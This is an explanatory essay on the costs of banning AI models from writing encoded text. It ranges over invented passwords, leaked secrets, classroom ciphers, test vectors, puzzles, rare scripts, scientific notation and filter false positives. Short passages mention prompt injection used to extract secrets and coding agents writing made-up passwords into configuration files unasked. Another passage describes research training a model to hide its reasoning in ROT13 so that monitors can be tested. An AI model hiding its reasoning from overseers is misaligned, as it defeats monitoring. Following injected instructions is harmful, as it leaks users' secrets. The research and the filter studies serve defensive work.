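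Recalling a well-known hash is occasionally useful. A user might ask why a download's checksum doesn't match and paste in a value beginning with e3b0c442. That is the SHA-256 hash of an empty file, so the download has failed completely. A model could still explain this under a ban, as long as it didn't print the full value.

### Inventing passwords and keys

Passwords that a model makes up look strong but are easy to guess. *Vibe Password Generation*, a study of several leading models by the security company Irregular, asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 separate conversations. The model gave only 30 different passwords, and one of them, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, came up 18 times.

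Irregular measured the weakness with Shannon entropy, which estimates how unpredictable a character is. If the possible characters have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

If each character is equally likely to be any of 70, a 16-character password has about 98 bits of entropy, or 6.13 bits per character. More than half of Claude's passwords started with G, so the first character had only 2.08 bits, and all 16 together had about 27. An attacker would need roughly 2²⁷, or 134 million, guesses, which an ordinary computer can make in seconds if nothing limits the number of attempts.

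Even 27 bits overstates how strong these passwords are. One password made up 36% of the answers, so an attacker who knew that someone had used this model and this prompt would often get in on the first guess.

Other models' passwords had similar patterns. Nearly all of GPT-5.2's started with v, and Irregular estimated that one had about 20 bits of entropy when it should have had over 120. Almost half of Gemini 3 Flash's started with K or k. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choice more varied, didn't noticeably improve Claude's passwords, even at the maximum.

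Intelligibberish's *88% of AI-Generated Passwords Can Be Cracked Within an Hour* (2026) reports on a test by Alexey Antonov of the security company Kaspersky, who tried to crack 1,000 passwords from each of three models. Within an hour, a standard cracking program on a modern graphics card recovered 88% of DeepSeek's passwords, 87% of Llama's and 33% of ChatGPT's. *Password Strength Analysis Through Social Network Data Exposure* (2025) also found that each model had its own patterns and that some produced more weak passwords than others. The rates depend on the model and the prompt, but all three studies found that models produce some weak passwords.

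People don't always know that they are using a password that a language model made up. Irregular found coding agents that wrote one into a configuration file, without being asked, while setting up a database. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually ran a proper random generator when asked to "generate" a password, but could make one up when asked to "suggest" one.

Blocking invented passwords would therefore help users. The command `openssl rand -base64 24` produces 32 characters with 192 random bits, and an agent can send the result straight into a file without the model writing it. But a ban on encoded-looking text would not reliably block invented passwords. One password Irregular found in agent-written code, `P0stgr3s!S3cur3#2024`, is so close to ordinary words that a filter might well let it through.

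Made-up identifiers are mostly a problem in real systems. A fictional UUID in a tutorial does no harm, and a row of zeros would often work just as well.

### Private keys and access tokens

Blocking is often right when the string is a real secret. A private key lets anyone who holds it log in, sign software or spend money as the owner. An access token gives similar power over an account with one service. If a model repeats either in an answer, the secret may end up in chat logs, screenshots and shared code. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 1,212-fold increase in leaked OpenAI keys.

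Agents also put secrets at risk. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords* (2026) warned that an attacker could extract any secret the model has seen through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the model reads. A filter that blocks secrets in answers would stop some of these thefts. It would seldom interfere with legitimate work, because a configuration file can refer to a secret by name and the program can fetch the value when it runs.

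The difficulty is that such a filter can't recognize a secret by its randomness. Take the full SHA-256 hash of "hello":

`2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824`

Almost any string of 64 hexadecimal characters is a valid Ethereum private key, including this one. Its characters have a measured entropy of 3.87 bits each, out of a maximum of 4 for hexadecimal, and a newly generated key would score about the same. Only how people use the string determines whether it is a harmless checksum or the key to someone's savings.

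Programs that search code for leaked secrets have had this problem for years. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* notes that scanners that look for fixed patterns or randomness often have high false-positive rates. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) found that a randomness test on published web scripts also flags base64 resources and file names that contain hashes. It recommends looking for the fixed formats of particular tokens, and for a label such as `apiKey` or `clientSecret` next to a random value. *Argus* (2025) also examines the surrounding code and the rest of the project, because a string's own features are not enough.

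Text that doesn't look random can also cause false alarms. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) ran scanners on 292,527 lines of code from four open-source projects. One scanner raised ten alarms, all of them false. Six were copies of a template for a web address, three were example passwords in documentation, and only one came from the scanner's randomness test, which had flagged a list of permitted characters. So a randomness test can raise few false alarms on ordinary source code, at least in these four projects. But agents also handle lock files and the output of Git commands every day, and these look much less like prose.

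A private key in a standard file follows a line that reads `-----BEGIN PRIVATE KEY-----`, and many GitHub tokens start with `ghp_`, so a filter can block both and still allow commit hashes. The filter will miss a secret that has no label or known format. A blanket ban would catch that secret, but it would also block every checksum.

### An agent that reverts a faulty commit

Suppose the tests for a web application start failing, and a developer asks an agent to find the commit responsible and undo it. The agent starts from commit `4e1a9c7`, where everything worked, and traces the failure to `b83f0d2`, which rewrote the code for handling dates. The older code needs version 2.3.1 of the `date-tools` package, which the team has since upgraded, so the agent also has to change the lock file.

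| Step | What the agent writes | Hashes to reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Set the range to search | `git bisect start HEAD 4e1a9c7` | 1 |
| Test commits until the fault appears | `git bisect run sh -c "npm ci && npm test"` | 0 |
| Read the faulty commit | `git show b83f0d2` | 1 |
| Return to the current version and undo the commit | `git bisect reset`, then `git revert --no-edit b83f0d2` | 1 |
| Look up the old package's hash | `npm view date-tools@2.3.1 dist.integrity` | 0 |
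| Edit the lock file | the present integrity value and its replacement | 2 |
| Report to the developer | "Reverted b83f0d2 in 91c47ae" | 2 |

The agent has to reproduce seven strings, two of which are repeats. With short commit hashes, they total 225 characters, 190 of them in the two integrity values. The agent copies every string from the developer's request or a tool's output.

A wrong character in the first command produces an error immediately, and the agent can try again, but one in the lock file may go unnoticed until a colleague installs the program the next day and npm rejects the package.

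A filter could also do harm by stopping the agent halfway. If it allowed the short commit hashes but blocked the integrity values, the project would have the old date code and the new package, a combination nobody has tested. The developer would have to work out which steps the agent had completed.

A careful agent could avoid most of these strings. Running `npm install --save-exact date-tools@2.3.1` updates the lock file automatically, which is better practice than editing it by hand and spares the agent from writing the two longest strings. If the last working version has a readable label such as `v3.1`, the agent can use that in the first command. Git also temporarily names the faulty commit `refs/bisect/bad`, and the agent can run `git tag faulty refs/bisect/bad` before ending the search to give the commit a lasting name.

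That leaves the two hashes in the report. The agent could identify the commits by title and date instead, but titles such as "Fix dates" tend to recur in a busy project. The developer would have to search for the right commit before checking what the agent had done.

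## What would teachers, students and puzzle makers lose?

In a codebreaking lesson or a puzzle, the student or player works on the encoded text itself, so the readable substitutes that would work for a login page are less useful. In most programming tasks, encoded text is a means to an end, and a tool can often supply it.

### Ciphertext for the classroom

Schools use old ciphers to teach mathematics and computing. The University of Southampton's *National Cipher Challenge celebrates record entries* (2017) reports that over 7,500 pupils from 800 schools entered one British contest. According to Wilson's School's *National Cipher Challenge*, contestants receive two encrypted messages a week for 10 to 12 weeks, each harder than the last. In Codebusters, an American event, teams of up to three have about 50 minutes to decrypt messages with pens and calculators (Science Olympiad, 2026).

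One cipher that many pupils meet is the Vigenère. At Trinity High, whose *Cypher Challenge* page describes the lessons, 13- and 14-year-olds learn both to write it and to read it. The cipher shifts each letter by an amount that depends on a keyword. If A is 0, B is 1 and so on up to Z, which is 25, the rule for each letter is

C = (P + K) mod 26

where P is the letter of the message, K is the letter of the key, and "mod 26" means subtracting 26 if the sum goes past 25. With the message ATTACKATDAWN and the key LEMON, which the writer repeats as often as necessary, the working looks like this:

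| Message | A | T | T | A | C | K | A | T | D | A | W | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | L | E | M | O | N | L | E | M | O | N | L | E |
| Sum | 11 | 23 | 31 | 14 | 15 | 21 | 4 | 31 | 17 | 13 | 33 | 17 |
| After mod 26 | 11 | 23 | 5 | 14 | 15 | 21 | 4 | 5 | 17 | 13 | 7 | 17 |
| Ciphertext | L | X | F | O | P | V | E | F | R | N | H | R |

The three T's become X, F and F, and the two R's in LXFOPVEFRNHR stand for D and N. A codebreaker who counts letters and assumes the most common one stands for E will fail to decode the message.

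The next lesson is usually how to break the cipher, and for that the student needs ciphertext without the answer. This message uses the same key:

`ELQQNEWMBQELQRBRW`

The group ELQ appears twice, ten letters apart. That often means that the same word met the same part of the key both times, so the length of the key probably divides ten. If the student guesses five, every fifth letter has the same shift, and the puzzle turns into five simple ones. (The message is THE CATS AND THE DOGS. Real exercises are longer, because a repeat in a text this short could be chance.)

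Under a ban, a model could still explain that repeated groups of letters reveal the length of the key, but the student would have no ciphertext to search for them. The model could ask the student to encrypt THE CATS AND THE DOGS, but the student would already know the answer. Someone else has to choose and encrypt the message, and a person learning alone with a chatbot has no one else to do that.

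Teachers also need to work out what went wrong in a student's answer. Four common mistakes give these results for ATTACK AT DAWN:

| Student's answer | Mistake |
|---|---|
| MYGPQWFGSOIS | numbered the alphabet from 1 instead of 0 |
| PPHMPZWHPNLJ | subtracted the key instead of adding it |
| LXFOPVMHOEIB | used up a letter of the key on each space |
| LXFOPVLXOEIB | started the key again at each word |

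The last two answers differ in only two letters. A model that couldn't write ciphertext could still tell the student that the first six letters are right and the error starts at the space, which may be all the student needs. But it couldn't show the right and wrong lines side by side, as a teacher would on a whiteboard.

The model's mistakes are a concern here too. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) gave models messages to decrypt, and one model turned "Patients with hypertension" into "patience with your expectations". Newer models decode much better. A mistake also does less harm in a lesson than in a login token. One wrong letter in a Vigenère ciphertext spoils only one letter of the message, and Codebusters gives full marks for most solutions with up to two errors.

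### Capture-the-flag exercises

Older students often learn computer security through capture-the-flag contests. Each challenge hides a short piece of text, the flag, and the student has to break a cipher or exploit a faulty program to find it. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that picoCTF, a platform at Carnegie Mellon University, has more than a million registered users. Its 2026 contest drew 14,286 people, including 4,338 in middle or high school. The National Cyber League's *Power Rankings* (2026) count 7,522 students in the league's spring contest.

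A ban on writing encoded text would hardly slow students who use a model to cheat, because they paste in the ciphertext and ask for the message, which is plain English. It would stop teachers from getting fresh exercises, because those have to contain ciphertext. Some teachers might still like the idea of a model that refuses to handle ciphers, since the median time before somebody solved a hard picoCTF challenge fell to 5 minutes in 2026, after ranging from 40 to 340 minutes over the previous five years. Kearns and colleagues think AI is the most plausible main reason.

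In *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?*, Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues (2026) studied 309 students on a university security course who sent 142,526 queries to an AI tutor during one semester. The course covers base64 and other encodings early on and cryptography in a later module. In that module, 231 of the students asked the tutor for help, in 2,134 conversations averaging 6.8 queries each. That is about 14,500 queries, or a tenth of the total.

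The tutor could probably answer many of those queries without writing encoded text. Across the whole course, 35% of queries were requests to check or fix something, 17% were about how to carry out a step, and only 3.5% were requests for a complete solution. One student working on AES, a standard modern cipher, asked how to turn a hexadecimal key into bytes, and the answer is a short Python command. The tutor would need to write encoded text mainly when it had to quote a student's incorrect output to explain what was wrong. Tompkins and colleagues analyzed the questions and left the tutor's answers for later work, so nobody knows how often that happened. The number of students who study ciphers is therefore a poor guide to how many answers a ban would block.

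### Published answers for testing a cipher

Programmers who write encryption software need known answers to test against, just as they do for base64. A cipher with a mistake still produces output that looks random, so nobody can spot the mistake by eye. The known answers are published as test vectors, each with a key, a message and the correct ciphertext.

Nir and Langley (2018), in *RFC 8439*, give several for ChaCha20, a cipher that protects a good deal of web traffic. In one of them the key is the 32 bytes from 00 to 1f, and the message is a piece of advice to graduates about sunscreen. ChaCha20 expands the key into a long run of bytes, called the keystream, and combines it with the message using an operation called XOR, which gives a 1 wherever two bits differ and a 0 wherever they match. The first three bytes are:

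| | L | a | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 4c | 61 | 64 |
| Keystream | 22 | 4f | 51 |
| Ciphertext | 6e | 2e | 35 |

The full ciphertext has 114 bytes, or 228 hexadecimal digits. Nir and Langley also print the cipher's internal numbers at several stages, so a programmer who gets the wrong answer can find the step that caused it. NIST, the US standards agency, offers similar intermediate values for debugging AES on its *CAVP Testing* page. For a test that repeats the cipher 10,000 times, these include the output of the first five repetitions and the last.

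Without these numbers, a programmer could still encrypt a message, decrypt it and check that the original comes back. For ChaCha20 that test proves very little, because encryption and decryption are the same operation. Applying XOR twice with the same keystream returns the message whatever the keystream is, so a program that computes the wrong keystream passes.

*we (web engine)*, an experimental web browser built to explore the limits of Claude, has both kinds of test, including all 228 digits of the sunscreen ciphertext. The project's first commit, by Le Fevre, lists Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author. Under a ban, a coding agent on a project like this could write only the test that proves little, and not the one that catches the error. It could write a script that downloads the specification and extracts the numbers, but the test would then fail whenever the network was down.

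### Explaining disguised malware

Defenders would lose less than teachers. Criminals often disguise malicious scripts so that analysts and security programs can't easily read them. An analyst might find this string in one:

`aHR0cHM6Ly9leGFtcGxlLmNvbS9h`

The string is base64 for `https://example.com/a`, and the analyst needs the decoded address to block it. The ban allows a model to provide that address and to explain what the script does. *Deconstructing Obfuscation* (2025) counts such explanations as an advantage of language models over conventional decoding programs. Models also cope better with unfamiliar disguises, according to *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026), which found that rule-based tools often failed on malicious programs unlike those they were built for.

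Analysts still have to check the results. In an earlier test that *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* cites, the best model got 69.6% of the web addresses and 88.8% of the domain names right in scripts from Emotet, a family of malware. Checking is easiest when each encoded string appears next to its translation. A model that couldn't print the string could give its line number instead, since the analyst already has the script.

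A detection rule is harder to write if the model won't write the encoded string. To find the same script on a company's other computers, the security team has to search for the encoded text as it appears in the file. The analyst could easily paste one string into the rule by hand, but doing this for fifty would be tedious.

### Puzzles, hints and spoilers

Someone who wants to discuss the end of a detective story without ruining it might write in ROT13:

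`Gur ohgyre qvq vg`

Replacing the string with a command doesn't work here:

`echo "The butler did it" | tr 'A-Za-z' 'N-ZA-Mn-za-m'`

Anyone who reads the command learns who did it. In a chat, the model can withhold the answer until the user asks, and many forums have a button that hides spoilers. ROT13 is still useful for a printed quiz, an email, or a website without such a button.

Geocaching, an outdoor game in which players hunt for hidden containers, is probably where most people encounter ROT13 today. According to Geocaching HQ's *Geocaching embarks on its next 25 years of community and global exploration* (2026), there are more than 3.45 million active containers, and 1,608,335 people found at least one in 2025. The website displays hints in ROT13 so that players don't read them too soon. The hint for *25 Years since GCF* (2025) ends with `ohg haqre fbzr onex` ("but under some bark"),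 and the page prints the key underneath. The site does the encoding, so a refusal by language models to write encoded text would not affect these hints.

Refusal would affect people who write puzzles for geocaching. Nearly 60,000 people hid a new container in 2025, and some of them make players solve a puzzle to find its location. The puzzle *Geocaching 101* (2019) teaches beginners ROT13. *PGP (Pretty Good Puzzle) Cache* (2006) uses RSA, a cipher that is secure only if nobody can split a large number into its two prime factors. The number in this puzzle is 3599, which is small enough to factor by hand (60² − 1 = 59 × 61).

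Cryptograms, escape rooms and alternate reality games, which spread a story across websites, emails and sometimes phone calls, also rely on ciphers. A parent planning an escape room for a birthday party might ask a model for a clue in Morse code:

`.-. . -.. / -... --- -..-`

This means RED BOX. The parent is allowed to know the answer, so an online Morse converter would work just as well. But somebody who asks the model to run the game needs a clue they can't read without decoding it, so the model can't give them plain text or a program that contains it. A model could still offer riddles and logic puzzles, which are often just as much fun, but not a code to break.

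### Research on what models can encode

Some researchers need encoded answers because they study models' ability to write them. Developers can monitor a reasoning model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but this would fail if the model learned to encode that reasoning. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, deliberately built a model that does this. They used a program to convert an open model's English reasoning to ROT13, then trained the model on 85,500 such examples. The trained model reasoned in ROT13 and answered in English.

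Fang and Marks then tried to recover the reasoning from the model's internal activity, without using the cipher. Their main tool, the logit lens, shows which word a model would produce if its computation stopped partway. It worked best around layer 58, where it often gave the English for the ROT13 word the model was writing. A second, smaller model pieced these words together into readable paragraphs, which recovered much of the original reasoning. The result may not hold for a code that a model develops by itself, because ROT13 corresponds to English letter by letter. The light training may also have left the model's English representations largely in place.

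A ban in commercial products would not have prevented this study, which used an open model because the researchers needed access to its internal activity. The ban would do more damage to tests of commercial models. Carlini wrote a test question in base64 that asks for the year after George Washington's birth and requires the whole answer to be in base64. The correct reply is `MTczMw==`, which is 1733 in base64, and a model under a ban would fail however capable it was. *Rashid* (2026) enciphers real languages to study how models learn a language they have never seen. If such a study asks for a translation into the disguised language, the model has to answer in ciphertext.

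A ban would also make it harder for outsiders to measure how well a commercial model can encode text, which anyone worried about hidden messages would want to know. The developer could exempt approved researchers or test the model before applying the rule, but independent researchers and students would need the developer's permission.

### Could a small program do all of this?

A supporter of the ban could reply that a model can write a program for these ciphers too. For the Vigenère example, three lines of Python are enough:

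```
key, text = "LEMON", "ATTACKATDAWN"
print("".join(chr((ord(c) + ord(key[i % 5]) - 130) % 26 + 65)
              for i, c in enumerate(text)))
```

This prints LXFOPVEFRNHR, and a teacher who knows some Python could adapt it to produce a different exercise for every student in the class.

A beginner first has to find somewhere to run the program, and may then type the message as people normally write it, "Attack at dawn". The program works only with capital letters and no spaces, so it prints `LDLUVBXSNGUKOH`, which is wrong, and gives no error message. A good model would probably, without being asked, write a program that handles lowercase letters and spaces, but a beginner can't tell from the output whether theirs does.

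A live contest suggests that a capable assistant does not remove this difficulty. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 players, 17 of whom had never entered a capture-the-flag contest. Fully automatic agents did best on the cryptography challenges, which Tang and colleagues attribute to an agent's ability to solve them by writing and running code. The players also ran code quickly, typically pasting the output back within 23 seconds of receiving a command. Yet those with more experience of AI succeeded in 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for those with little. The less experienced players also accounted for 91% of the errors that came from the assistant's safety rules, often because of how they had worded the request.

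Ready-made websites suit beginners better than programs do. NC Science Olympiad, which organizes the contest in North Carolina, advises students to practice by making ciphers for each other in an online tool that needs no programming. Science Olympiad's *Codebusters* page links to more than 30 practice tests and a program for writing exams. A teacher who wants a standard cipher and has access to these sites would lose a few minutes at most.

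These sites are less helpful for a student who is learning alone and wants exercises that suit their level. A model could write a program that fetches a random sentence from an online book and encrypts it, which would keep the answer secret. But the sentence might be too short to break or full of unusual names. The model also would not have the original text, so a student who wanted a hint would have to paste in the ciphertext, and the model would have to break it first.

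## Which languages and notations could be mistaken for cipher?

A filter may mistake Cherokee or a molecule's formula for encoded text because its training text contained so little like either. The people who write such text aren't using a code, and unlike people who set codebreaking puzzles, they may not know that it looks encoded.

Filter designers already group languages with encodings. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes a filter for AI agents, and its list of possible disguises includes base64, percent-encoding, pinyin (Chinese spelled in Latin letters) and Swahili, which has tens of millions of speakers. The list gives a harmless example for each, such as a Swahili sentence asking for help learning the language, so the designers evidently want to allow ordinary use. A ban on everything the filter can't read would block these harmless uses too.

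### How tokenizers split rare scripts

A language model works on tokens, and a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into them. Many tokenizers learn where to cut by a method called byte-pair encoding:

1. The program starts with text as single bytes.
2. It finds the pair of neighbors that occurs most often in a large sample of text and joins them into a new token.
3. It repeats this, often more than 100,000 times, until common words are single tokens.

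A script that hardly appears in the sample gets few joins or none, so its letters stay in pieces. Most scripts also start with more pieces per letter than Latin does. *Between words and characters* (2021) explains that UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, uses one byte for a basic Latin letter and several for letters of other scripts.

| Script | Word | Characters | Bytes | Characters per token if every byte is a token |
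|---|---|---|---|---|
| N'Ko | ߒߞߏ ("N'Ko") | 3 | 6 | 0.50 |
| Cherokee | ᎣᏏᏲ ("hello") | 3 | 9 | 0.33 |
| Tifinagh | ⴰⵣⵓⵍ ("hello") | 4 | 12 | 0.33 |
| Adlam | 𞤀𞤣𞤤𞤢𞤥 ("Adlam") | 5 | 20 | 0.25 |

West Africans use N'Ko to write the Manding languages and Adlam to write Fulani. Each Cherokee character stands for a syllable. Moroccan schools teach Tifinagh, the script of the Amazigh (Berber) languages.

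The worst case, in the last column, does happen. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) found that a standard tokenizer built for 101 languages still used exactly three tokens per character for short Tifinagh words. Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, ran four widely used tokenizers on scripts from around the world, and all four split 25 scripts, including Adlam, into bytes. N'Ko and Cherokee did slightly better, but Cherokee still needed 13.6 times as many tokens per character as English. Adlam needed 20.9 times as many, and Limbu, a script of the eastern Himalayas, needed 31.7 times as many.

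A language can also have this problem even if tokenizers generally cover its script. Sindhi, a major language of Pakistan, uses the Arabic script with letters that Arabic and Persian lack. *A Corpus-Driven SentencePiece Unigram Tokenizer for Sindhi* (2026) notes that a tokenizer without these letters has to split them into bytes or drop them.

Cipher breaks into short tokens for the same reason, so a filter can look for text with few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, took about 20,000 English prompts and disguised each one in five ways, including base64 and a Caesar cipher, which moves every letter three places along the alphabet. In their example, a 613-character English passage takes 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token, and its enciphered version takes 294, or 2.1 characters per token. With a threshold of 2.92 characters per token for GPT-4o's tokenizer,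 the filter sorted 99.8% of the texts correctly.

Every script in the table scores far below 2.92. By this measure, a Cherokee greeting looks much more like cipher than real cipher does. Giving each Cherokee character its own token would raise the score only to 1, which is still too low.

Zychlinski and Kainan found that the method failed on Chinese and Arabic, so they added a second test, which runs the text through the tokenizer of GPT-2, an old model trained almost entirely on English. The tokenizer splits most non-Latin letters into fragments that, when decoded one by one, add up to more characters than the original text had. The filter can use this difference to detect another script and avoid applying the English threshold to it. But the second test doesn't help languages written in plain Latin letters, such as Zulu or romanized Hindi. Their words are also rare in the training text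 and could well fall below the threshold.

### Perplexity, a measure of unlikely text

Some filters measure how badly a language model predicts a text. Suppose that the model gives each token a probability, based on the tokens before it. For a text of *N* tokens, the perplexity is

PP = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N)^(−1/*N*)

If the four tokens of an English phrase have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01, their product is 0.0001 and the perplexity is 10, the same as if each token were picked from ten equally likely ones. Four tokens in a language that the model predicts poorly might have probabilities of 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.005, which gives a product of 0.00000001 and a perplexity of 100. A filter that blocks text with a perplexity above 50 would allow the English phrase but block the other one, as it would block random letters.

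When a tokenizer splits a script into bytes, whether a filter blocks the text can depend on what the filter measures. Each Tifinagh letter has three bytes. The first is always the same and the second has only two possible values, so even a weak model soon learns to predict them. If the three bytes have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.02, the perplexity is only 4.5 per token but 93 per letter. A filter that measures perplexity per token might let the text through, while one that measures it per letter, or counts characters per token, would block it, and the designers may have chosen the measure without considering Tifinagh.

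Researchers proposed perplexity filters to catch strings of nonsense that attackers add to their prompts. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested one filter that scores the whole prompt and another that scores it in ten-token chunks and flags the prompt if any chunk is too improbable. The second filter would cause problems for language teaching, because one line of Cherokee could get a whole page of English flagged. According to *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of attacks and defenses, Alon and Kamfonas found in 2023 that perplexity alone could produce many false positives.

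Programs that try to detect AI-written text often rely on perplexity too, and their thresholds can work badly when applied to other languages. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) tested such detectors in 18 languages and found that most of them largely failed on Chinese, Arabic, Greek and Cyrillic text, and on Czech and Polish, which use Latin letters with many accents, so the problem isn't limited to rare languages. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) found that detectors wrongly flagged 76 of every 1,000 passages that people had written in Kazakh. Resetting the threshold using other human writing in Kazakh cut this to 8, with a margin of error from 1 to 37.

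### Why filters can't always tell which language they are reading

A filter could identify the language first and then apply a threshold suited to it. However, language identification programs often misidentify small languages.

In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) checked how well such programs had sorted web text by language. Volunteers read about 100 lines from each of 205 collections. They found no usable lines in 15 collections, and less than half was usable in 87. Much of the "Shona" in one dataset was really Kinyarwanda, and much of the "Hawaiian" was Twi, a language of Ghana. Romanized text did especially badly. In one dataset, 100% of the Urdu in its usual script was correct, but only 0.5% of the Urdu in Latin letters was.

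Kreutzer and colleagues then tried to clean up the worst collections with a better language identifier. The typical share of good lines rose from 13.8% to 43.9%, but the program also threw away 77.5% of the good lines. In Lingala, spoken in the two Congos, the share of correct lines rose from 8% to 80%, but the program removed half of the genuine Lingala. A blanket ban on encoded text would similarly block legitimate answers along with the ones it targets.

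Newer programs cover more languages. One of them, GlotLID-M, covers 1,665, according to *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (2026). The paper also cites a 2024 test of 670 languages in which ChatGPT often misidentified African languages or refused to answer. But nobody knows how accurate the programs are for the rarest languages. *CommonLID* (2026), a test built with native speakers, explains that the little text available is mostly religious, and that developers have already trained on it, so none is left for a separate test. An operator therefore couldn't use existing data to find out how often a filter misreads such a language.

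### Everyday writing that looks encoded

Rare scripts are only part of the problem. Plenty of people write familiar languages in unfamiliar ways.

| Writing | Example | Meaning | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanized Hindi | kal milte hain | see you tomorrow | people texting on a Latin keyboard |
| Arabic chat spelling | 7abibi | my dear | the same |
| Scots | A dinna ken | I don't know | novelists, poets and speakers |
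| Braille | ⠓⠑⠇⠇⠕ | hello | braille teachers, sign makers |
| Phonetic transcription | /θɔːt/ | "thought" | language learners, speech therapists, singers |
| Runes | ᚠᚢᚦᚨᚱᚲ | the first six runes | students, museums |
| Klingon | tlhIngan Hol Dajatlh'a' | do you speak Klingon? | *Star Trek* fans |

The 7 in "7abibi" stands for an Arabic letter of a similar shape. Zychlinski and Kainan's disguises included leetspeak, an internet spelling that also replaces letters with digits. A filter that checks only how text looks can hardly tell an affectionate message in Arabic from leetspeak. Many people also mix languages within a sentence, as in "kal office jaana hai?" ("do we have to go to the office tomorrow?"), so a program that assigns one language to each text cannot label these sentences correctly.

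Basic braille is an encoding, because it replaces each letter with a fixed pattern of dots by a public rule. A strict ban would therefore cover it even if the filter could read it perfectly. Blind users could still read the model's answers, because a braille display converts ordinary text automatically. The ban would affect a teacher who wants a braille reading exercise or a designer who wants to check the braille on a door sign, but both could use an online converter instead.

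Phonetic transcription is harder to replace. A learner can manage with "thawt" for "thought", but a speech therapist recording exactly how a child says a word needs symbols that ordinary spelling doesn't have.

Scholars of ancient languages often transliterate texts into Latin letters, and the result can look as strange as the original. Egyptian scribes left out the vowels, so the word for "good" or "beautiful" is transliterated as *nfr*. Under a ban, a model could still explain the word to students but could not give them a passage to translate.

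Some constructed languages are more likely than others to be mistaken for cipher. A filter would probably recognize Esperanto, which has regular spelling, novels and a large Wikipedia. Klingon is much more likely to look like a password because it has capital letters in the middle of its words.

### Molecules, proteins, chess positions and APL

Scientists and hobbyists have their own notations, which they designed to be short and exact.

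| Notation | Example | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| SMILES | `CN1C=NC2=C1C(=O)N(C(=O)N2C)C` | caffeine |
| InChIKey | `RYYVLZVUVIJVGH-UHFFFAOYSA-N` | caffeine |
| Protein sequence | `FVNQHLCGSHLVEALYLVCGERGFFYTPKT` | one of the two chains of human insulin |
| DNA sequence | `GAATTC` | the place where a common laboratory enzyme cuts DNA |
| FEN (chess) | `rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/4P3/8/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKBNR b KQkq e3 0 1` | the board after White moves the king's pawn two squares |
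| ABC (music) | `CCGG AAG2 FFEE DDC2` | the start of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" |
| APL | `(+/÷≢)3 1 4 1 5` | the average of five numbers, 2.8 |

SMILES notation describes a molecule atom by atom. Caffeine, for example, is CN1C=NC2=C1C(=O)N(C(=O)N2C)C. Letters stand for atoms, an equals sign for a double bond and parentheses for a branch, and matching digits mark the two atoms that close a ring. Without the first C, the string describes theophylline, an asthma drug. Chemists paste these strings into programs that draw the molecule or predict its properties.

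An InChIKey is a hash of a molecule's structure. A chemist can paste caffeine's InChIKey into a search engine and find pages about caffeine in any language, although the name "caffeine" would work nearly as well. But a newly designed molecule has no common name, and its systematic name may be longer and harder to read than its SMILES string.

Protein sequences use one letter for each of the 20 standard amino acids. Swapping the P and the K near the end of the insulin chain gives insulin lispro, a fast-acting version that many people with diabetes inject. A model could describe this swap to a student in words, but a biologist comparing whole proteins needs the letters.

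Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity and could cause many false positives. It gives no error rates for chemical or musical notation, but both are at least as far from ordinary prose.

A ban would cause users less trouble in some of these fields than in others. Programmers can replace the APL with `mean([3, 1, 4, 1, 5])` in most other languages, but that doesn't help those whose company's software is in APL. Describing a chess position in words takes a short paragraph, and someone then has to set up the board by hand.

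These notations also have strict rules, so a small program can check most of them. Each row of a chess position must add up to eight squares, and chemistry software can turn a SMILES string into a drawing or look it up in a database. A filter with the right tools could parse them better than it parses many languages. DNA needs more caution because a few sequences are dangerous. Companies that make DNA to order already check orders against lists of these sequences, and blocking every string of A, C, G and T would be a crude substitute for that screening.

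### What safety filters do with text they read badly

An early warning came from a filter on training text. The makers of C4, a huge collection of English web pages, removed every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, used a statistical model to estimate each page's dialect and found that the list had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. Only about 31% of a sample of the removed pages fell into mainly sexual groups. Others were about medicine, law or politics.

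The word list had nothing to do with encoded text, but it shows that a rule can remove pages in one dialect at nearly seven times the rate of another without mentioning either dialect. If developers train a later filter on the remaining pages, only 0.07% of which are in African American English, that dialect will be rarer in the filter's training text than in everyday use.

Current filters usually make the opposite mistake with small languages and let harmful text through. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems in eleven languages, using hateful sentences without insulting words and harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as arguments against it. One of the larger filter models, Qwen3Guard 8B, missed 8.6% of the hateful sentences in English and 77.1% in romanized Hindi. It wrongly flagged 26.2% of the harmless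 sentences in English and 19.9% in romanized Hindi, its lowest rate in any language tested. Judged by false positives alone, it would appear to handle romanized Hindi best.

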